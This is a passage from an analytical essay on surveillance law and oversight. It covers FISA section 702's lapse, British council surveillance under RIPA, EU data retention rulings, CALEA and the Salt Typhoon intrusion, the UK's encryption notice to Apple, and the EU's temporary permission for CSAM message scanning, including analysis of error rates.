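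Collection continued anyway, because existing orders remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Providers must still comply and remain protected from lawsuits. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a new one-year authorisation in March, so the authority continues until 17 March 2027, by the Brennan Center's calculation. After that, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

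An executive order may be another way to continue the surveillance after the lapse. In June two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to prepare one, "if necessary". If a president issued it, the surveillance might again rest on executive authority alone, as it did in 2001, and the sunset clause would have removed the statute's safeguards along with its powers.

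In November three senior officials asked Congress to restore section 702, and supporters in both parties hoped to attach the measure to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the measure to the bill so late without proper debate. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled the matter as of 18 November.

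### Britain's councils

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) covered much more than terrorism from the beginning. Its listed purposes included preventing crime or disorder, protecting public health and collecting taxes, although newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. The government presented it mainly as a way to bring existing surveillance within human rights law. Before RIPA, a council could send an officer to watch someone's house without following any statutory procedure. The Act required a designated official to approve such an operation as necessary and proportionate, and gave people a tribunal to complain to.

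The Act gave the police, the intelligence services, customs and the tax authority access to communications data. It also let the home secretary add other public bodies by order. In June 2002 the government published a draft order adding many more, including every local council, several government departments and the Food Standards Agency. After an outcry over what critics called a "snooper's charter", David Blunkett, the home secretary, withdrew it and admitted a mistake. A revised order, which took effect in January 2004, still included hundreds of councils. They could obtain subscribers' details and itemised lists of the numbers a person had called, but not "traffic data", such as where a phone had been.

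Opponents had won real concessions, but most of the bodies eventually gained access. Parliament approved the order but had no power to amend it, which is the usual weakness of secondary legislation.

The case that made RIPA notorious involved physical surveillance, a power councils had held under the Act from the start, not phone records. In early 2008 Poole Borough Council in Dorset suspected that Jenny Paton, Tim Joyce and their three children did not live in the catchment area of the school they had applied to. For about three weeks officials watched the family's home and followed their car, noting when the mother and children came and went. The family did live there. In 2010 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the council had acted unlawfully, since checking a school application was not a proper purpose under the Act and the surveillance was not necessary. Officials could have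 visited the family or asked for more proof of address.

Like Poole, other councils used surveillance for minor matters. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, counted 8,575 council surveillance operations in two years, including some for dog fouling and breaches of the smoking ban. Some of the other operations were reasonable. Trading standards officers, who work for councils, investigate loan sharks and rogue builders, whose victims are often old or frightened. A ban on council surveillance would have protected those offenders too.

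The coalition government that took office in 2010 restricted these powers. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a council needs a magistrate's approval before it can use covert surveillance or obtain communications data. A separate order limited covert surveillance by councils to offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, plus sales of alcohol and tobacco to children. School applications and dog fouling fall well outside these limits. Ministers made the order using the same kind of delegated power that their predecessors had used to widen access.

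### The Data Retention Directive and its fall

The European Union went further than Britain or the United States in one respect, by requiring companies to store records about everyone. Governments pressed for the Data Retention Directive after the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, and the EU adopted it in March 2006. Phone and internet companies had to keep data on the source, destination, time and location of all communications for six months to two years. The purpose was to investigate "serious crime", which each member state could define for itself.

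Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the Irish rules, and more than 11,000 people joined a similar case in Austria. The Court of Justice ruled on both in April 2014. It found that such records can reveal a person's habits, movements and friendships, and that keeping them without telling anyone is likely to make people feel under constant surveillance. The judges called this interference with privacy particularly serious, even if nobody ever looked at the data.

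The court accepted much of the governments' case. It found that the directive did not destroy the core of the right to privacy, because it excluded the content of messages, and that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. It also found retention suitable, since the records could help investigators even though some criminals would use anonymous services.

The directive failed the necessity test. It covered everyone who used a phone or the internet, including people with no conceivable link to crime and those, such as lawyers, whose communications were confidential. It set no objective limit on which officials could see the data or for which offences, and required no prior approval by a court or independent body. The retention period did not depend on how useful each type of data was. The security rules were too weak, and companies could store the data outside the EU, where no European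 authority could properly supervise it. The Court declared the directive invalid from the day it took effect.

Police forces had a serious argument for keeping data about people who were not under suspicion. Without it, detectives could not trace the earlier movements of a suspect whom nobody had noticed before. The argument is weaker on how long to keep the data. The European Commission's own 2011 evaluation had found that about 90% of the data authorities requested was no more than six months old, while the directive allowed storage for up to two years.

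### Hadopi and the return of retention

Many national data retention laws stayed in force after the ruling. In 2016 the Court held that these laws could not require blanket retention either, but in 2020 it began to allow exceptions. Governments could order general retention for a limited time when they faced a serious threat to national security, and could require providers to keep IP addresses to fight serious crime.

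The next exception concerned copyright. Hadopi, a French agency that is now part of the media regulator Arcom, pursued people who shared films and music without permission. Agents for the rights holders joined file-sharing networks and noted the IP addresses of people offering the rights holders' works. Hadopi then asked internet providers for the names behind those addresses. It sent a first warning and then a second, and could refer persistent cases to a prosecutor. The usual penalty was a fine of up to €1,500 for failing to secure one's internet connection, which is hardly a serious crime.

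La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argued that the agency therefore had no right to the data. In April 2024 the full Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that an IP address and a name reveal little by themselves. If providers keep them strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can build a picture of a person's private life, the interference is not serious, and a government may justify it by the need to fight crime in general. The Court added that an IP address may be the only means of identifying someone who commits an offence online, so refusing access could leave such offences unpunished.

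The Court set a limit for repeated cases, because the titles of several works might together reveal someone's political opinions or sexual orientation. At the final stage, the agency can link a person to such titles only after a court or independent body approves, and the approval cannot be automatic.

Taken alone, the judgment is sensible, because a person who receives a warning letter suffers much less than one whose movements the police can reconstruct for two years. But the EU first required retention after bombings that killed nearly 250 people, and 18 years later its highest court was approving the use of retained IP addresses against people who shared films. Much now depends on whether providers keep the data apart, which customers cannot check.

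The EU has been working towards new common rules on data retention. In 2024 an expert group set up by the Commission and the member states recommended a law that would cover messaging services as well as phone companies. In June 2025 the Commission announced an impact assessment, with any proposal to follow in 2026 at the earliest. Including messaging services would extend the duty to a new layer of technology, and some of those services collect very little data about their users.

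### What expiry dates and courts achieved

Section 215's sunset clause achieved little while the programme was secret. Congress faced seven deadlines before Snowden's disclosures and extended the power each time. It imposed limits at the eighth, after the disclosures and after a court had rejected the government's reading of the section. The deadline helped because Congress had to act to keep the power. The Oversight Board had made a similar case for change more than a year earlier, but its report set no deadline for action.

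Sunset clauses also give a power's supporters regular opportunities to enlarge it, as they did in 2024. An expiry date is also weaker if old orders or investigations remain exempt. A short transition has some merit because it lets legislators argue without fearing that intelligence will stop overnight. The exception for section 215 is harder to defend because it has no end date.

Courts took about as long as legislators. Eight years passed between the Data Retention Directive and its annulment, and nine between the secret approval of bulk collection and the ruling in *ACLU v. Clapper*. Courts also depended on someone being able to sue. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed an earlier challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. The ACLU overcame that obstacle only because Snowden had leaked an order naming its phone company.

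Court review does not always limit these powers, either. The surveillance court approved the phone records programme for years after hearing only the government's side. In *Clapper* and *Digital Rights Ireland*, the courts also heard from opponents. *Digital Rights Ireland* binds legislators more tightly than *Clapper* did. Congress could have reversed *Clapper* by explicitly authorising bulk collection, whereas the EU's legislators cannot override the Charter with another directive.

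Britain applied both a sunset clause and court review to its power to retain communications records. After the 2014 ruling, the government rushed an emergency retention law through Parliament in about a week, with an expiry date at the end of 2016. That deadline led to a thorough independent review, long debates and then a permanent law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The new law also let the government order companies to keep records of the internet services people connect to. Ten days before the emergency law expired, the Court of Justice ruled against it. Ministers later restricted access to the more revealing records to serious crime and created an independent office to approve most requests.

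## Access to encrypted data: American wiretap rules and Britain's orders to Apple

Communications data shows who contacted whom, but investigators often need to know what people said. Encryption can keep that from them even when a judge has approved the search. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the National Security Agency had designed. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators with legal authority to listen. Technology companies and civil liberties groups opposed the plan. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could block the government's access and still use the encryption. Using the chip was voluntary and hardly anyone bought it, so the government had abandoned the plan by 1996.

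### What phone companies had to build

Congress had more success with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which dealt with phone networks rather than encryption. Police had once tapped a phone by finding the copper wire that ran into the house, but digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding made this harder. The House report on the bill, *103d Congress Rept. 103-827*, gave its purpose as preserving the government's ability to intercept calls under a court order or other lawful authority, while protecting privacy and without impeding new technology. The Act gave the police no new right to listen, as that right still came from older wiretap statutes.

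The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) requires carriers to be able to isolate one customer's calls, identify the numbers involved, and send both to investigators at another location without alerting the customer or exposing other people's calls. For example, if a court authorises a tap on a suspected drug dealer, a phone company employee activates it, and the company's equipment sends a copy of each call to a line that the police have leased. The employee is a safeguard, because the Act does not let the police switch on a tap inside the company's premises by themselves.

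Congress added other limits. Law enforcement officials may not dictate the design of a network or ban a product. A court can enforce the Act against a carrier only if investigators have no reasonable alternative, which is a kind of necessity test. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. The Act also exempts "information services", including electronic messaging and file storage.

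### The extension to the internet

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to apply the Act to broadband and internet telephony. They complained that some providers had not built systems that allowed interception and that this was already hampering investigations.

The FCC agreed in August 2005, under a power it had never used before. The Act let it treat a company as a carrier if the company's service involved switching or transmission, replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", and treating it as a carrier was in the public interest. In *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), the FCC reasoned that routers direct internet traffic much as switches direct calls. In 1994 people had used their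 phone lines to dial up the internet as well as to make calls, so broadband replaced a substantial part of what those lines did, and internet telephony replaced the calls. The FCC found that covering both would help law enforcement without holding back competition or innovation.

The exemption for information services was a bigger obstacle. According to the House report, "Internet service providers are not subject to CALEA", and the FCC had classed broadband as purely an information service under another telecoms statute with a nearly identical definition. The FCC now applied the Act to broadband transmission but left email storage and web hosting exempt. It pointed out that in the same House report, sending an email was covered and storing it was exempt. Among internet phone services, the rule covered only those that connect to the ordinary phone network, although the FCC also began to consider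 covering the rest.

Universities and other opponents sued, and in June 2006 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the rule by two votes to one in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*. The majority held that Congress had expressly left the FCC to decide which new services to cover. Under the law at the time, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they thought another reading was better.

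Judge Harry Edwards dissented. He accepted that the FCC could cover internet telephony, but not broadband. The Act defines an information service as one that works "via telecommunications", so he argued that excluding transmission from the exemption for information services would leave nothing exempt. He said an agency that wanted more authority should ask Congress for it. Senator Patrick Leahy, the Act's main sponsor, agreed that the ruling went against Congress's intent. According to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, he complained that it stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006".

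Edwards probably had the better reading of the text, but the FCC had a sensible practical argument. If a suspect can move the same conversation from a phone line to a broadband connection, a law meant to preserve wiretaps fails unless it covers both. Opponents doubted there was much of a problem to solve. EFF noted that courts issued only eight orders for internet wiretaps in 2005, down from twelve in each of the two previous years, and that the official report listed no difficulty in carrying them out. The report excludes foreign intelligence surveillance, so the real demand was higher.

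The FCC extended the Act's duty to a new layer of technology, broadband, without changing the Act's purpose. It acted openly, after receiving thousands of pages of comments, under a power that Congress had delegated with written criteria. But Congress had not clearly chosen to cover broadband. Courts would now examine such an extension more closely, because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned the rule of deference that had decided the case, though it left earlier rulings in place. The extension did not remove the limit on decryption, which is still in the Act.

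### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had penetrated American broadband providers and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The public evidence only partly supports the conclusion that CALEA let China listen to Americans' calls.

On 13 November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecoms companies, stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. According to the fuller quotation in TechTarget, the hackers also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says they also obtained the systems that phone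 companies use to carry out such orders.

Officials have not publicly established that the hackers first got in through the wiretap systems or used them to record calls. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), an official declined to say which foreign intelligence systems the hackers had accessed. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, guessed from the wording of the first press report that the hackers had attacked a company that sits between the government and the providers, but the official statement a month later described intrusions into the phone companies' own networks. The hackers could also have stolen call records from a company that had never built a wiretap system, since companies keep such records anyway.

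Even so, a list of wiretap targets would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it could show which of the service's agents the FBI had found. According to The Record, officials said in December 2024 that the hackers probably still had access to the networks. The officials recommended that Americans use encrypted communications.

### Technical capability notices

British ministers have a power that Congress withheld in 1994. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a technical capability notice to a telecoms operator, a term that covers companies such as Apple. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that a notice requires the company to develop and maintain the ability to carry out future warrants, which can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance.

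The home secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. The company can ask for a review, which involves a technical board and a judicial commissioner. It can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that ruled against Poole council's surveillance of a family. The company may not reveal that a notice exists without the home secretary's permission, so customers cannot tell whether the government has required a change to a product they rely on.

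### The orders to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice about iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally holds the keys to most iCloud backups and can open them when it receives a valid legal demand. Customers who turn on a feature called Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple cannot read their backups. *The Washington Post* revealed the notice on 7 February.

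Later that month Apple withdrew the feature in Britain but kept it available everywhere else. New British users could no longer turn it on, and existing ones would have to turn it off to keep using their iCloud accounts, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Apple also challenged the notice at the tribunal. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but the judges refused in April 2025. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty then brought their own claim with two individuals.

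Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports from court papers that the first notice applied to iCloud users anywhere in the world and to several categories of data. The notice required Apple to remove encryption where this was "reasonably practicable", so that the authorities could obtain data under a warrant.

American officials objected strongly, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The Home Office reportedly issued a new order in September, limited to British users, and on 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances". Apple began a second challenge in July 2026. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes its target as the narrower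 demand.

The government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment (2026) says that *The Times* had cited Home Office sources confirming the order and the *Financial Times* had quoted British officials discussing it. The home secretary gave evidence that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" it. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that she gave no details of the investigation into the leaks. She also produced no assessment that the disclosures of April 2025 had harmed national security.

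On 19 November 2026 the judges rejected her argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Keenan and Basri say this was the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. They expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027, partly in private. The full terms of the notice remain secret, and Advanced Data Protection is still unavailable to new users in Britain.

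American pressure seems to have done more to narrow the order than any safeguard in the British Act. The narrowing protected Americans, but British users had no foreign government to argue for them.

### The argument over lawful access

Investigators argue that encryption removes a power that democratic societies have long accepted. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson, who said after the November ruling that a judge can authorise the search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that "the online world is no different". On this view, the notice only preserves the access to backups that Apple had provided for years, much as CALEA preserved wiretaps. Police can hack a suspect's phone, but this is expensive and often fails. They can also examine his communications data, but it does not include what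 he said.

The argument is strong when the only evidence of a planned attack or a child's abuse is in an encrypted account, but such cases are hard to count. The FBI said it had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the 2017 financial year despite having legal authority, but admitted in 2018 that it had overcounted. Press reports put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000.

The best-known reply is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve other computer scientists and security experts. It accepted that investigators had a genuine need for access but argued that nobody knew how to provide it safely. Many services create a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so that a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep those keys or a copy of the messages. It would also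 make software more complicated and so more prone to flaws. Whoever held the keys would become a target for criminals and foreign spies. The paper also asked which governments would get access, since a company that can decrypt messages for one country will find it hard to tell another that it cannot.

In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested a way for investigators to read encrypted messages while leaving the encryption intact. A messaging company would secretly add an investigator to a suspect's chat, and the suspect's phone would encrypt a copy of each message for the investigator. But the app would have to hide the investigator's presence, and since everyone uses the same app, the company would have to give every customer software that could hide a participant from them.

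The government's position is somewhat easier to defend for backups. Apple already knew how to hold its customers' keys, so it did not need to invent a new system, and most iCloud users had never turned the feature on. *Keys Under Doormats* still applies to those who had, because their data is safer if Apple holds no keys for a hacker to steal.

### *Podchasov v. Russia*

The European Court of Human Rights has already ruled against one decryption duty, in *Podchasov*. The Russian law that imposed it also required messaging services to store the content of all messages for up to six months and records of them for a year. In 2017 the security service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not decrypt its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" without weakening them for everyone. One court fined the company, and another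 ordered internet providers to block it.

Anton Podchasov was not one of the six, but the court let him complain because the law affected everyone who used the service. It found that storing everyone's messages and giving the security services direct access to them, without adequate safeguards, violated the right to private life. It also held that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, for much the same reason Telegram had given.

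The ruling helps Apple and the campaign groups but does not settle their cases. Britain's notice, like the Russian law, affects people whom nobody suspects. But a British warrant needs a judicial commissioner's approval, and the government says it never has direct access to a company's systems. Apple also withdrew an optional feature in response, instead of building a way into encryption that its customers continued to use. The tribunal may have to decide whether losing that option is itself a serious interference with privacy.

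### Can access be confined?

Unauthorized people may use the access, and authorized people may use it for the wrong purposes. Law can do more about the second risk. For three decades, CALEA has required phone companies to maintain wiretap systems, and investigators still need lawful authority to listen to a call. The limit on decryption has also lasted, probably because Congress wrote it as a specific exemption and did not let the FCC alter it.

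CALEA and British notices require companies to be ready for whatever surveillance other laws allow, and neither sets its own list of purposes. The 2016 Act permits warrants on national security grounds as well as for serious crime, although the Home Office described its powers as "purely about preventing serious crime and pursuing criminals", according to The Star's *Apple appealing against UK 'back door' order, tribunal confirms* (2025). If Parliament later allowed warrants for lesser offences, the government could use the same capability for them without a new notice.

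In 2016, American prosecutors showed how quickly demand for access to locked phones can spread. The FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock the phone of a dead terrorist in San Bernardino, California. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789 and said the request concerned one phone, but Manhattan's district attorney said he had 175 locked Apple devices he wanted to open. A judge in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case. The FBI then found another way into the San Bernardino phone and dropped its demand, so no appeals court decided whether the act allowed such orders.

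No law can stop a foreign spy from using access that a company has built. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped the phones of about a hundred people in Greece, including the prime minister. Investigators established that the intruders had secretly activated the lawful interception software in Vodafone's network, which makes this case firmer evidence than Salt Typhoon. Good security can make such an attack less likely, and a company that keeps no keys still has other weaknesses. But access built for the police is one more thing the company must defend for as long as it has to maintain it.

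In June 2025 the European Commission promised a Technology Roadmap on Encryption for 2026, to identify and assess technical ways of giving investigators lawful access while protecting cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It also plans to give Europol, the EU's police agency, better decryption tools from 2030. The roadmap does not oblige any company to decrypt anything. Tools that let Europol open a seized phone would be fairly easy to reconcile with *Podchasov*, but a duty to build access into every messaging service would face the same objection as Russia's law.

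## The European Union's temporary permission to scan private messages

British notices and Russian decryption orders are meant to help investigators read the messages of people they suspect. In the European Union, several large companies instead check messages from all their users, looking for CSAM and for adults who are grooming children. They do this voluntarily, but since the end of 2020 they have needed an exception from the EU's ePrivacy directive, which protects the confidentiality of messages against companies as well as the police. Legislators adopted the exception in 2021 as a three-year stopgap. It has since lapsed and returned, and the EU is now negotiating over whether to make it permanent.

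### Known images, new images and grooming

Suppose a man emails a copy of a photograph that the police seized from someone else years ago. His email provider's software calculates the photograph's fingerprint, or hash, and checks it against a list of hashes of confirmed CSAM. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a different hash. A perceptual hash describes the picture's visual pattern, so it can still match if he crops the photograph or adds a filter. After a match, the provider reports him to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American clearing house, which forwards the report to the police in his country. Nobody can recreate a picture from its hash, and the check reveals nothing about pictures not on the list.

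This method is very accurate. The most widely used tool is Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) cites an estimate, based on testing, that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate is no more than one in 50 billion. But a match shows only that two pictures are nearly the same. The picture is illegal only if the people who compiled the list judged it correctly.

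Hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has reported yet. For new images, some providers use classifiers, programs trained on examples to recognise a type of content. This is harder because a classifier has to tell abuse from a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath. Detectives particularly want to find new images because they may show a child whose abuse is still going on. Offenders can also now generate abuse images with AI, and NCMEC's reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

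To detect grooming, software looks for suspicious patterns in a conversation and estimates the probability that an adult is soliciting a child. A provider that flags conversations at a lower probability will catch more groomers but also flag more innocent chats between teenagers and their uncles or football coaches. On Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, moderators confirmed grooming in about 87 of every 100 conversations that the software flagged for it.

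### The shared database of terrorist content

Companies soon found another use for hash matching. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. European governments had been pressing them to remove Islamic State propaganda. If one company found a recruitment video, it could add the video's hash so that the others could look for copies on their own services. In 2017 the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs the database.

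At first the database covered only material connected with groups and people on a United Nations sanctions list. In March 2019 a white supremacist who was not on the list murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack. The companies then began sharing hashes of videos that attackers make of their own crimes. In 2021 the forum announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and publications branded by violent extremist groups.

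There was a good reason for each step, but no legislature voted on any of them. Mistakes are also more likely with terrorist content than with CSAM, which is illegal almost everywhere whatever the context. A journalist, by contrast, may show part of an attack video, and a human rights lawyer may keep it as evidence. The hash is the same whoever has the file, so someone has to look at how the person is using it.

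As with Cleanfeed, companies put the technique to a new use, in this case finding terrorist videos. The organisations that list CSAM did not add these videos to their lists. The EU's exception for private messages allows scanning only to combat the sexual abuse of children, although the technique can be used more widely. Some governments doubt that this limit will last. In November 2025 Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, cited a leaked memo in which Italy feared that it would be extended to other crimes.

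### A three-year exception

Companies had been scanning messages for years when a new EU telecoms code extended the ePrivacy directive to web-based email, messaging apps and internet calls on 21 December 2020. The change removed the legal basis for the scanning, which many legislators supported. Regulation 2021/1232, adopted in July 2021, restored that basis by suspending the relevant parts of the directive until August 2024.

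The 2021 law was meant to last until the EU had permanent rules, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. When negotiations over them stalled, legislators extended the exception in April 2024 to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the Commission asked for two more years.

This time Parliament resisted. On 11 March 2026 it adopted a narrower position than the Commission's but could not reach agreement with the member states. On 26 March it rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

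Four companies said they would keep scanning despite the lapse. According to the preamble to the law that later revived the exception, providers cannot rely on general data protection law alone, which suggests that the companies had no right to continue. The lapse also ended the exception's safeguards, including its rules on human review and annual reports. Section 702's expiry risked ending that law's safeguards too.

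### How the exception came back

In late June the member states' representatives backed reviving the lapsed law (Tar, 2026, *EU countries back reviving expired temporary rules on child sexual abuse material*). The Council of the EU, in which the governments sit, adopted its text on 2 July. When Parliament voted a week later, members again favoured rejection, by 314 votes to 276. But rejecting the Council's text at second reading requires a majority of all members, or 360 votes, so abstentions and absences in effect helped the law to pass.

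Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, attributes the law's passage to a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The manoeuvre was within the EU's rules, but it undid much of the effect of the expiry date, because opponents had to find a majority to stop the exception when supporters would otherwise have had to find one to keep it. Opponents outnumbered supporters but fell 46 votes short of that majority.

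Opponents did win an important change. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out client-side scanning before encryption. France consented so as not to delay the law, but in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) it expressed "serious concern" about such broad wording. The Council completed the adoption on 23 July, and the law, Regulation 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028.

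The law does not cover audio and sets conditions on the scanning it allows. Providers must use the least intrusive technology available. They may scan text only for patterns that suggest abuse, using tools that cannot determine what a conversation is about. An employee must confirm a new image or a case of suspected grooming before the provider reports it. Providers may keep the data for no more than 12 months and only for listed purposes, such as reporting the suspected abuse, handling the user's complaint or answering police requests about sexual offences against children.

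The last condition is a strong form of purpose limitation, and legislators have kept the exception to its original subject through two renewals. What has grown is its duration. Legislators adopted it for three years, but by April 2028 it will have applied for more than six, not counting the gap. Because Parliament and the Council debated each renewal in public, this is open extension rather than creep in Koops's sense.

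### What the Commission found

The 2021 law required the Commission to report on how the scanning worked and whether it was proportionate. The Commission's second evaluation, published in November 2025, covers 2023 and 2024. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo supplied data, but they measured errors differently.

| Company | Error rate in 2023 | Error rate in 2024 | What the company counted |
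|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Files flagged by hash matching that reviewers did not confirm as CSAM, as a share of flagged files |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions it reversed, as a share of appeals |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items and accounts it restored, as a share of items it had acted on |
| Microsoft | Not given | Not given | It said it had too little data |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |

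None of these rates measures how often a company flags an innocent message. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 files its software flagged, so its 0.54% is a share of flagged files, not of all the files scanned. LinkedIn's rate of zero is based on one appeal in two years. Meta's users appealed over about 76,900 items in 2024 and got about 1,800 back, but its rate counts a wrongly flagged item as a correct detection if the user did not appeal.

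The European Commission acknowledged that the information it received was incomplete. The law required error rates for each technology, but the companies gave only combined figures. They did not use the Commission's standard form, which they said had arrived too late. They also did not say whether they had used the least intrusive methods or carried out the required data protection assessments. Several governments sent incomplete statistics, and only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their conviction figures covered only cases that began with NCMEC reports.

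The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive answer on proportionality, but that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". It said that thousands of children had been identified and that companies had removed millions of images and videos. It also thought it wrong to require a minimum number of rescued children, given the harm abuse does to each child.

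The number of children identified is uncertain, because 19,344 of the 22,473 in the 2024 national totals were in Germany, whose figures may include cases unrelated to the internet. Austria, which counted only children identified through NCMEC reports, found six that year and received about 18,000 reports. Reports can also help in cases where they don't identify a new child. Many contain images of victims the police already know, and removing those images spares the victims further harm. A report can also lead to an offender whom nobody suspected.

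The Commission is probably right that voluntary reporting has helped many children. Its reasoning on proportionality is weaker, because a lack of evidence against a measure does not show that it is necessary. This was the second evaluation to find serious gaps. The first, in December 2023, reported similar problems, but legislators still extended the law four months later. Such reviews can do little if the companies and governments that hold the figures face no consequence for withholding them.

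### Small error rates and billions of messages

Microsoft told the Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, or roughly one in 370,000. When such material is this rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

If Microsoft had used a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent items, it would have flagged about 9.6 million of them. Even if the classifier also found all 26,000 real cases, more than 99% of its flags would have been wrong. An error rate of one in a million would have produced about 9,600 wrong flags, just over a quarter of the total. At the rate estimated for PhotoDNA, Microsoft could expect fewer than one wrong flag.

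This kind of error rate is easily confused with the kind in the companies' reports. The Commission cites Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, as saying that its classifier can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on how much CSAM there is to find. Both of Thorn's figures can be true only if about one in eleven of the scanned items is CSAM, which might be the case in a test collection but not in ordinary email.

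An employee has to check new images before they are reported, so the police would not receive all 9.6 million false reports in the example. A provider can also set a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more abuse. But at 0.1%, employees would have to look at some 26,000 innocent people's files a day, and many of the pictures would be intimate, because those are the ones a classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

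The same classifier works much better on people who are already under suspicion. Suppose the police have grounds to suspect a group of users who hold a million images between them, 10,000 of which are CSAM. An error rate of 0.1% would then produce about 990 wrong flags alongside up to 10,000 correct ones. This is a practical argument for targeted searches, in addition to the legal one. But targeted searches cannot find an offender whom nobody suspects, and the police raised the same objection to limiting data retention to suspects.

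### Negotiations on a permanent law

The Commission's 2022 proposal, which critics call "Chat Control", went much further than the temporary exception. It would have let authorities order services to search for CSAM and grooming, including in end-to-end encrypted messages, which would have required client-side scanning. In November 2023 Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages and insisted that any detection order be a last resort, limited in time and approved by a judicial authority. After years of argument, the member states also dropped compulsory scanning of encrypted messages. They agreed on a negotiating mandate on 26 November 2025, and the first negotiation with Parliament followed on 9 December, according to Agence Europe's *Online child sexual abuse material* (2025).

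Since then the two sides have disagreed mainly about whom companies may scan. According to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), the Council wants to let companies scan all users if they choose, while Parliament wants to require them to scan suspects. Parliament's version would leave most people alone, whereas under the Council's, users would have no say in whether a company scans their messages.

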